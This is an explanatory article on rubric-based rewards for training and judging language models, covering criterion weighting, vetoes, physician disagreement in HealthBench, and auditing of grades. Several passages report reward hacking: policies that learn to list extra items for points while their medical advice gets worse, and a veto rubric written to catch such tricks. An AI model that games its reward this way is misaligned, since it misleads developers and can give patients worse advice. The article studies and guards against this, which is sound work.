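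The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The implicit version did best overall. It raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, compared with grading without a rubric. The general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones.

The team also reported absolute scores from a smaller experiment, in which they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Grading without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%, and grading against a reference answer led to 31.7%. The implicit version scored 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. A reference answer alone accounted for nearly eight of the twelve points gained. When the rubric-writing model had no reference answers,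 the score was 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference baseline, but the difference in this table is only 0.3 points.

They suspect that the explicit version did worse because fixed weights are brittle and hard to tune. A judge given the whole rubric can detect that two criteria repeat each other, or that answer C leaves a possible meningitis patient at home. But the judge was told to give only a rating, so an auditor who finds a 7 can't tell which criteria the answer failed. With 16 answers and ten possible ratings, some answers also have to tie.

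The explicit version is easier to audit, but the conversion from labels to numbers needs checking too. The prompt for writing rubrics specified numerical weights as well as labels, with 5 for an essential criterion and −1 or −2 for a pitfall, but after the conversion a pitfall counted for nine-tenths as much as an essential criterion. The wording of pitfalls also needs checking. An answer should meet a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake, but one in the team's sample medical rubric begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes an answer that makes the mistake. If the judge received the criterion in this form, a positive weight would have rewarded the error.

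### How much do the weights matter?

Gunjal and colleagues also tested training with parts of their rubrics removed. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the model's score on the 1,000 HealthBench prompts from 37.2% with the full rubrics to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

Robyn Dawes made the classic argument for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In predicting outcomes such as which applicants would do well in graduate school, formulas that put the predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally generally did better than experts' overall judgments. They often did about as well on new cases as formulas with carefully fitted weights. Choosing the right predictors and knowing whether a high value of each was good or bad mattered most.

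Part of the reason is mathematical. If five unrelated criteria vary equally and have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their weighted total has a correlation of 0.90 with their unweighted total. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the two totals rises to 0.97. An expert's choice between 3 and 4 points for a criterion will therefore usually change the ranking very little.

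*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when judges used rubrics to choose the better of two answers. On 350 pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. With refined, equally weighted criteria, its accuracy rose to 70.0%. It reached 72.4% when a model assigned the weights, and 73.3% with a correction for overlapping criteria. Changing the criteria therefore moved accuracy by 27 points, while changing the weights moved it by about three. The gain from 72.4% to 73.3% is roughly three pairs, but the three weighting methods finished in the same order with another judge and on a much larger dataset.

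### Correcting for overlap

To refine a rubric, Shen and colleagues start with eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits that criterion into more specific ones. The method drops criteria that favour an answer from a weaker model over one from a stronger model, and a language model removes near-duplicates. On JudgeBench, the refinement increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

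The remaining criteria can still overlap. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate, which falls as this ratio rises:

(w · μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw)

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how well each criterion points to the better answer, and Σ measures how much the criteria's errors vary, separately and together. Overlapping criteria tend to make the same errors, which increases the denominator. Estimating μ would require human preferences, which the team didn't want to depend on, so they estimate the overlap from unlabelled answers and set the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a list of ones. This method, called whitening, is equivalent to converting the criteria into uncorrelated scores and weighting those equally.

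Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it. If two criteria have equal variance, a correlation of 0.9 with each other and no correlation with the rest, each gets a weight of 1/√1.9, or 0.73. Together they count 1.45 times as much as an independent criterion, instead of twice as much. Two exact copies would count 1.41 times as much. Scaling the two explanation criteria in the fever rubric as exact copies would reduce their combined 6 points to 4.24, and C would still beat B, whereas deleting the duplicate would restore the tie.

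### Which criteria are informative?

Educational testing offers a more elaborate way to estimate weights. Item response theory is a statistical model that describes each question on a test by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A question that everyone gets right doesn't help an examiner to rank the students. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria as test questions and answers as students:

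probability of meeting a criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

In this formula, z is the answer's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If one answer's quality is half a unit above a criterion's difficulty and another's is half a unit below, a discrimination of 2 gives them probabilities of 84% and 16% of meeting the criterion. A discrimination of 0.5 gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the verdict is much weaker evidence of which answer is better.

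A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, assuming beforehand that most answers are near average. Two answers with equal points can therefore receive different rewards. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, under their model, if the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is ideal at every level of quality. For example, "Names a plausible diagnosis" may separate terrible answers from mediocre ones but be useless for comparing two good ones.

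The gains in training were uneven. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than a weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. With Qwen3.5-2B it satisfied 0.2 points fewer, and with Llama-3.1-8B 0.1 points more. Each setting had only one training run, so it's hard to know how much of these differences was due to chance. The reduction in judge requests is more convincing. When the method used only the half of the criteria predicted to be most informative, it made 49% fewer requests to the judge in medicine and science, and its average score stayed within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used every criterion.

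The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Their method ranked a "met" verdict above a "not met" one 79.5% of the time with estimated discriminations and 79.4% of the time when every discrimination was 1, although the difficulties still varied. The small difference fits Dawes's argument for equal weights.

The main safety concern is that an informative criterion isn't necessarily an important one. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, and they don't use the experts' points in the reward. If good and bad answers mention a rare but deadly drug interaction about equally often, the criterion for mentioning it has low discrimination and gets little weight, however many points a pharmacist gave it. They also assume that the criteria are independent once quality is known, but they found that similarly worded ones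 still overlapped. To reproduce a reward, an auditor would need the network as it was at that step of training.

### Does Dawes's argument survive training?

Dawes's applicants had taken their tests before anyone chose a formula, but training can change a policy's answers to suit the formula. The policy will tend to meet whichever criteria are easiest. A criterion that used to correlate with good answers may then stop doing so.

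*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by changing how the criteria are combined while keeping their wording fixed. Its main medical experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO three times for each method. A language model graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which were not used in training and include whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in the text.

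| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The experiment supports only half of Dawes's argument. Changing the weights made almost no difference, at least for the weights tested. But simple addition, which works well for prediction, cut appropriateness by more than half. With the same criteria, an overall score from the judge did about 11 points better. This agrees with the result in *Rubrics as Rewards* and means that how the criteria are combined matters, as well as which ones are chosen.

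The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculating the weighted sum. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore gain much more by mentioning extra relevant items than it loses by omitting its main recommendation.

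None of the methods in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, although that model's cautious answers failed most of the coverage criteria. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain why.

### Vetoes and groups

A large enough weight can stop minor criteria from outweighing a vital one. In the fever rubric, the other criteria total 9 points, so if sending the user to emergency care were worth 10, an answer that left it out could never outscore one that included it. A second priority of this kind would need a weight greater than the combined weight of everything below it. The numbers soon become unwieldy, so a veto is simpler.

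*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes a system with more than 10,000 rubrics in which failing a critical criterion can cancel the rewards from all the others. Once an answer is good enough on one criterion, further gains on it earn less, which encourages balanced improvement. Pairs of criteria can also be worth more or less together than separately. The system also widens the reward differences between high-scoring answers, which would otherwise be small.

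The team's example of a critical criterion is one that detects reward hacking. After early training runs, they examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks by type and wrote a rubric to detect them. Later training was more stable and could run longer. Their finished model averaged 70.5 on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, up from 65.3 before training. That gain came from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the veto helped.

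*CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics, writes the veto as a formula:

final reward = ordinary reward × product of the verdicts on the veto criteria

Each verdict is 1 or 0, so a single failure reduces the reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels not only the credit from the rubric but also the credit for a correct final answer.

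If emergency care becomes a veto criterion in the fever example, A and B keep their scores of 12/14 and 9/14, while C and D get zero. C's advantage falls from 0.10 to −0.98, so training now discourages it. But D's advantage is also −0.98, so the reward no longer distinguishes D, which recommends a home remedy, from C, which doesn't. If none of the sampled answers mentioned emergency care, all the rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt, even though that is where it most needs to improve. Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. With four veto criteria and a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, about 19% of answers that meet all four would get zero, if the errors are independent.

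Grouping the criteria is less drastic. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, and the groups' points are added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a version called ProRubric, in which a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric reached 36.8 for appropriateness in medicine, about the same as using one overall score, while giving a separate verdict on each group. A variant with partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

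*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of how the criteria in each rubric depend on one another, and uses it to adjust the scores before adding them up. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong drug might earn little for explaining the dose. An auditor then has to check the graph as well as the verdicts.

A poor grouping can also reverse the ranking of two answers. If the fever rubric groups "sends the user to emergency care" with "explains why the symptoms are dangerous", and the question about confusion or rash with the warning against home remedies, B scores 0 because it fails one criterion in each group, while C scores 6/14. If emergency care is instead grouped with avoiding home remedies, and the explanation with the question, B scores 9/14 and C 5/14. A physician would probably accept either grouping and notice the difference only after seeing how each one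 ranks real answers.

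## Does a rubric make reviewers' judgments comparable?

A rubric could make judgments comparable in two ways. Physicians who apply the same rubric to the same reply might reach the same verdicts, and physicians who each write their own rubric for the same patient might rank the replies in the same order. The first kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the second. Two physicians may agree that answer B in the fever example leaves out the explanation, yet one of them may think the rubric shouldn't have included that criterion. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa usually measure only the first kind of agreement.

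### Physicians applying the same criteria

HealthBench's developers had physicians grade model replies to check the automated judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on the 34 consensus criteria. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply in one conversation, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders.

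The physicians marked "met" 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 65%, so kappa is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the differences between verdicts come from, using a method called variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, each verdict can be written as a sum:

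verdict = overall mean + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

A statistical model estimates how much each part varies. If some physicians passed nearly everything and others almost nothing, the leniency term would have a large variance. It turned out to be very small. (The paper uses "rubric" for what is here called a criterion.)

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical deviation from the mean pass rate |
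|---|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% | – |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret these shares using terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. A physician who fails more replies than colleagues, whatever the subject, contributes *level noise*. One who is average overall but strict about home remedies and lenient about missing questions contributes *pattern noise*. One who would give a different verdict on the same reply next week contributes *occasion noise*. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 2.4% as level noise and the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined.

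The second of these is too high because their model has no term for the reply. Suppose one reply tells the user to go to hospital and another doesn't. If both physicians pass the first and fail the second, they agree completely, but the difference between the two replies still goes into the remainder.

The published figures allow a rough correction. With yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise. The other 23 percentage points of the remainder are differences between cases that the physicians agreed on. Disagreement is still by far the largest part of the total variance, but it is about three-fifths rather than four-fifths.

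The criterion's share also includes some pattern noise. When the researchers added a term that let each physician be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, it accounted for about half of the 15.8%. Differences in how physicians read particular criteria therefore seem to matter about three times as much as their general leniency. No physician graded the same case twice, so the amount of occasion noise in the rest is unknown.

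### What makes physicians disagree?

Borgohain and Mariathas tried many ways of predicting which cases would split the physicians, and most failed. Knowing the criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria that called for a value judgment caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length measures together explained about 1% of the disagreement. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians didn't agree more within their own specialty, although this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

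The rate varied somewhat by topic, from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for asking the user for more information.

Physicians disagreed most about borderline replies. The disagreement rate was 1.9% for replies that nearly everyone passed and 38.5% for the group with a pass rate below one half. Part of this pattern is circular, because the researchers measured a reply's quality by the same physicians' votes, and two graders who disagree always produce a pass rate of 50%. When the researchers left out the vote in question, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3.0% of it.

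The most useful result concerns missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Uncertainty was *reducible* if the user had left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously, and *irreducible* if medicine has no clear answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
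|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 28.0% corresponds to odds of 0.39 and 13.2% to odds of 0.15. The odds ratio of 2.55 covers missing context and ambiguous phrasing together. For insufficient context alone, which had a separate label, the odds were 1.56 times as high.

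Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty had no effect, possibly because physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree on whether a reply admits that the evidence is unclear. But when the user hasn't given their age or said whether they are pregnant, each grader may imagine a different patient.

Adding the missing facts to the test conversations may be an easy way to reduce disagreement. But the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the conversations being compared may differ in other ways. A better experiment would add the missing facts to a random half of the conversations and have physicians grade both halves. Adding facts also changes what the test measures. If a good reply to a vague question begins by asking for the patient's age, a version that supplies the age can't show whether a model would have asked.

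### The same rubric with different answers

*ClinConsensus* compared two groups of physicians who graded the same answers separately. The first had 90 members, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45, nearly all fully qualified specialists. Eleven models had answered 250 cases with 30 criteria each, which gives 82,500 matched decisions per group.

Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772. With the same cases and criteria, it ranged from 0.706 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers attribute the low values to plausible answers that leave something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. This fits the HealthBench result for borderline replies.

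The choice of graders may be another reason. The second group used between 21 and 31 annotators for each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only between 4 and 12 for each of the other seven. With only four graders, one unusually strict physician can lower the agreement considerably.

The benchmark also compared three automated judges with both groups of physicians.

| Compared with | First group | Second group |
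|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained judge agrees with each group better than the groups agree with each other. It learned from more than 50,000 verdicts, so it probably imitates something like an average physician. Individuals tend to be closer to the average than to one another, so the judge's higher agreement doesn't make it a better judge than a physician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, gives the same warning about judges that seem to outperform experts when compared with the experts' mean rating.

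Reviewers can score much higher against adjudicated labels than against each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians had an F1 of 0.756 with each other, but scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which were set after an adjudication settled their disagreements. A judge that scored 0.80 against those labels would appear to beat the physicians if the developer compared it with their F1 against each other, and to lose to them if the developer used their scores against the final labels.

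A fair comparison measures human and model raters in the same way. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians grade five models' answers to 200 questions. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. Comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine raised the average to 0.709. The best automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. It therefore agreed with the majority slightly less than a typical physician did, although its score was higher than the 0.612 average between pairs of physicians.

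HealthBench's own judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 with physicians, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with one another, depending on the theme. Automated judges don't always agree with physicians as closely as physicians agree with one another. On 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with the original benchmark, automated graders working in English scored between 0.667 and 0.674 with physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 with one another.

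The German study also shows how the mix of right and wrong answers affects these statistics. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, got 13.6% of the questions right. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, raw agreement was lower, at 82.9%, but kappa was higher, at 0.656. Raw agreement and kappa therefore rank the two sets of verdicts in opposite orders, because the figures imply chance agreement of about 71% for the small model and 50% for the larger one.

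### Would two experts' rubrics rank answers alike?

To test the second kind of comparability, several experts must write rubrics for the same case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, did this for 823 clinical encounters, 736 of them real. The system under test, Hyperscribe, listens to a consultation and updates the patient's record. Twenty clinicians took part, with two working independently on each encounter.

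Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes written by different versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, usually about five. A language model used the rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers kept the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

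They then tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, each of which wrote ten notes per encounter. The same language model scored every note with both clinicians' rubrics and with a third rubric by OpenAI's o3, so each encounter had three rankings of the ten notes. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of notes:

tau = (pairs that both rankings put in the same order − pairs that they put in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

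Identical rankings give a tau of 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. Ten notes form 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two rubrics rank about 35 of the pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.38 means about 31.

| Versions of the system | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
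| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

Even in the early versions, two clinicians' rubrics ranked roughly a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. GRPO rewards a model for how its answers compare with one another, so if a developer replaced one clinician's rubric with the other's, training would push the model towards some notes that the first rubric had pushed it away from.

Clinicians may disagree more than their rubrics show. Every rubric had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating what was already in the chart, so two of the roughly five criteria in each had the same purpose across rubrics. Some clinicians also started from a ready-made draft. Of the 5,797 rubrics they created, 3,060 passed the validation test, which excluded judgments that a clinician couldn't turn into criteria a machine could apply. Clinicians found treatment plans and the patient's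 emotions among the hardest things to express as criteria.

In the last three versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other less than before, and o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' did with each other. Shah and colleagues give two reasons. The first is *ceiling compression*. The notes had become so good that most scores were close to 100%, so only small differences were left to rank them by. This explanation is convincing because a quarter of the notes now had full marks, and even one reviewer's preference between two excellent notes may be close to random.

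Their second reason is that the model-written rubrics improved. They argue that ceiling compression alone would have lowered o3's agreement with the clinicians too, but that agreement rose slightly. However, o3 appears to have written one rubric per encounter, 823 in total, and the researchers applied the same rubrics to all seven versions. If so, the rubrics can't have improved, because only the notes changed. Perhaps the newer notes no longer contained the errors that only a clinician would have listed, and the remaining differences were in matters that every rubric covered, such as completeness.

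If so, o3's rubrics would work well for comparing good notes and less well when a new version brings back an old kind of error. That would be a reason not to rely on them to detect when a system has got worse. Shah and colleagues recommend them for this, among other uses, though they want clinicians to keep writing some of the rubrics. Leaving the rest to a model is much cheaper, since a clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and o3's about two cents. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study and employs several of its authors. The rubrics measured only how accurately a note recorded the visit, so the results may not carry over to medical advice.

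### Making reviewers comparable

To make verdicts comparable, a team first has to have reviewers grade some of the same answers. If one physician grades only cardiology and another only dermatology, a difference in their pass rates could come from the physicians or from the answers. Philipp and colleagues gave all ten physicians the same 200 questions and divided another 3,600 among rotating pairs of nine of them. Rotating the pairs allows indirect comparisons. If A shares questions with B, and B with C, a statistician can estimate how strict A is compared with C.

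Adding reviewers also makes the average more reliable. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a Korean study, the reliability of one reader's score for an essay's organization was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the mean of three readers it was 0.83. A standard formula predicts this gain, where r is the reliability of one reader and k is the number of readers:

reliability of the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

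If one physician's reliability is about 0.36, the kappa from HealthBench, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about seven physicians per case for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80. HealthBench usually had two. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so it doesn't apply if they all overlook the same drug interaction.

Calibration sessions try to reduce the disagreement itself. Reviewers grade a few answers alone, compare their verdicts, and agree on how to treat similar answers in future. Asking everyone to be "a bit stricter" would address only level noise, which is small in the HealthBench figures. It would be more useful to discuss borderline answers on particular criteria, such as whether "see a doctor soon" counts as sending the user to emergency care, and to write the decision into the criterion. However, reviewers may come to agree closely on a convention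 that outsiders would reject. Philipp and colleagues held no such sessions, so their physicians' kappa of 0.612 measures agreement between independent judgments.

The statistical remedy is to estimate each reviewer's severity and remove it from the scores. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, do this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

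log(chance of the next higher rating ÷ chance of the current one) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the dimension − threshold between the two ratings

For a yes/no criterion, the threshold can be treated as part of the criterion's difficulty. The equation then resembles the item response model that Yazdani and colleagues used to weight criteria, with an added term for the reviewer. Suppose an answer's quality is 1 and the criterion's difficulty is 0. A lenient reviewer with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 and passes the answer 82% of the time, while a strict reviewer with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0 and passes it 50% of the time. Once both severities have been estimated from answers that both reviewers graded, a pass from the strict reviewer can count as stronger evidence of quality.

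Differences in physicians' leniency account for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench's individual verdicts, but they are still worth correcting because developers compare averages. Each physician gave 327 verdicts on average. Over that many, the other variation mostly cancels out and would typically shift a physician's pass rate by about 2 percentage points, whereas leniency doesn't cancel out and typically shifts it by 7. If two physicians each graded a different model, the difference in their leniency could easily be larger than the difference between the models.

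Severity is also a bigger problem with automated judges. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models differed from human raters in severity, use of the rating scale and sensitivity to question order. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that the usual evaluations would mostly miss these differences.

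The effect of a steady difference in strictness between judges depends on how a developer uses the scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models rated every text, so the difference cancelled out when comparing one text with another. It doesn't cancel out when a developer applies a fixed pass mark or compares scores from different judges. In GRPO, one judge normally grades the whole group of answers, so a stricter judge that takes the same amount off every reward doesn't change the advantages.

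Rasch models can't remove most of the disagreement between reviewers in HealthBench, because that disagreement depends on the case and not on how strict each reviewer generally is. They also treat strictness as a bias to remove, although the strictest reviewer may be the only one who knows that two drugs shouldn't be taken together.

### Should reviewers have to agree?

Training needs a single reward for each answer, so a developer has to turn conflicting verdicts into one number. The usual solution is adjudication, in which another expert settles the disagreement. In the German study, 2,770 of 18,000 answers had no majority after the first two physicians voted, some because a physician had abstained. A tenth physician's vote settled 91.6% of these, and 2.0% of all answers in the benchmark ended up without a consensus label.

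Adjudication works well when one reviewer has missed something. If the advice to go to hospital is in the last line and one physician didn't read that far, a third physician will find it. But when the reviewers have read the same words and disagree about how to classify them, the adjudicator only adds another opinion.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar examination answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The marking rules allow 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't mention missing citations. One examiner gave the answer 1 point, and the others gave it 7 and 8. The three automated judges all detected the missing section and gave the answer between 5.5 and 6.

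The three examiners' mean score is 5.3, which is close to the automated scores but far from any examiner's own score. A benchmark that used the mean as its correct answer would reward judges for matching a score that none of the examiners gave. According to the study, the split is legitimate. Averaging won't resolve it, but the bar council could by deciding how much to deduct for a missing citation and adding that to the rules.

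Agreement also isn't evidence of quality. In *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), language models played panels of medical specialists who reviewed and revised a joint report. The panels approved the report unanimously in 97.8% of 3,040 runs. The rate was about 98% even for the model whose reports were rated lowest. Human panels may behave differently, but their members can also agree because they want to finish or because they defer to a senior colleague.

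The alternative is to keep every verdict. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, compares the models with all the human ratings and treats each rating as an equally plausible reference. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this approach for medical benchmarks because, with a single label, a judge that sides with a minority of physicians looks the same as one that is simply wrong.

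Individual verdicts can also be used to calculate the reward. If two of three physicians think that a reply explains the danger, a criterion worth 3 points could earn 2. But the fraction doesn't show whether the explanation was half adequate or whether one physician had a different standard. This method also needs enough reviewers. With two per case, as in most of HealthBench, the only possible values are 0, ½ and 1, and a ½ could reflect real disagreement or one careless click.

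For a safety criterion, giving partial points when reviewers disagree may be the wrong choice. If one physician in three believes that a reply would keep a meningitis patient at home, two-thirds of the points is too generous. A developer might prefer to withhold the points until someone has examined the objection, and accept some false alarms. For other disagreements, such as those about tone, the majority's view will usually do. If the developer keeps the original verdicts, it can make this choice for each criterion and change it later.

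### Can easy questions buy agreement?

Adding criteria that nobody could dispute to a rubric raises agreement. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 difficult criteria by tossing coins. They agree on about 50, so their kappa is about 0. The rubric then gains 50 criteria that every answer obviously meets, such as "replies in the user's language", and 50 that every answer obviously fails. The reviewers agree on all 100 of these, which brings their agreement to about 150 of 200. Each reviewer still marks about half the criteria "met", so chance agreement is still about 50%. Kappa over all 200 criteria is now about 0.50, although the reviewers are still tossing coins on every criterion that requires judgment.

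Correcting for chance protects against misleadingly high agreement only if it is done separately for each criterion. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* reports a criterion on which the human raters were unanimous for 93% of the answers to one task, but alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was only 0.15. Nearly every answer got the same rating, and the raters agreed little better than chance on which answers should get a different one.

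A low alpha on such a criterion doesn't necessarily make it useless. Even if almost every reply avoids recommending a dangerous drug combination, a rubric should still penalise any reply that recommends one. A random sample may contain no such replies, so to find out whether reviewers can recognise them, a team has to include enough of them in the test, or write some.

Removing the difficult criteria can also raise agreement. In *What Users Cannot See*, two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a chatbot soothed the user, but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. The second question may well be more important if the user is planning something harmful. The Korean essay readers agreed well on organization and poorly on creativity and natural phrasing. Deleting those two criteria would improve agreement, but students would get no credit for an original idea.

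## Can a rubric score be audited?

Suppose a patient complains about a chatbot's advice, and an auditor finds that similar answers earned 12 of 14 points in training. The auditor has to trace those points to particular criteria and each verdict to words in the answer, repeat the grading, and find out who wrote or approved the criteria. High agreement between reviewers doesn't explain how the answers earned their points.

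When a score is a weighted sum, anyone can trace the points by redoing the addition. Repeating the grading is harder. Chen and colleagues include reproducible evaluation in their definition of a rubric, but a language model judge can change its verdict from one run to the next. Developers usually limit this by setting the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0. Singh (2026) points out in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 don't accept that setting when they reason before answering. A provider can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so a different verdict a year later doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. If the developer graded a sample of answers several times at the start and kept the results, an auditor could see how much variation is normal.

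A record can also be readable without showing what caused a verdict. A judge might quote the sentence telling the user to go to hospital, even though it would have credited any reply that sounded cautious. Singh cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) for the finding that a model's explanation need not reveal why it gave its answer. Asking for the reasons before the verdict doesn't solve this, because the judge may have settled on the verdict before writing them. To find the cause, someone has to change the reply, or the part of it the judge can see, and grade it again.

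### A quote for every verdict

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a three-stage system that produces a detailed, readable record without changing the judge model.

In the first stage, a language model compiles a human rubric into a fixed checklist. For school essays, the checklist has 20 items under four headings, such as the writer's position and the use of evidence. The checklist also specifies the kind of evidence each item needs. A claim or a spelling mistake needs a quoted sentence, the development of an argument needs a passage, and a judgment about overall flow needs a short diagnosis with supporting quotes. If no quote could settle an item, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the item for human review. RULERS then saves the checklist with a hash, a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone edits the file. It uses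 the same checklist for every essay.

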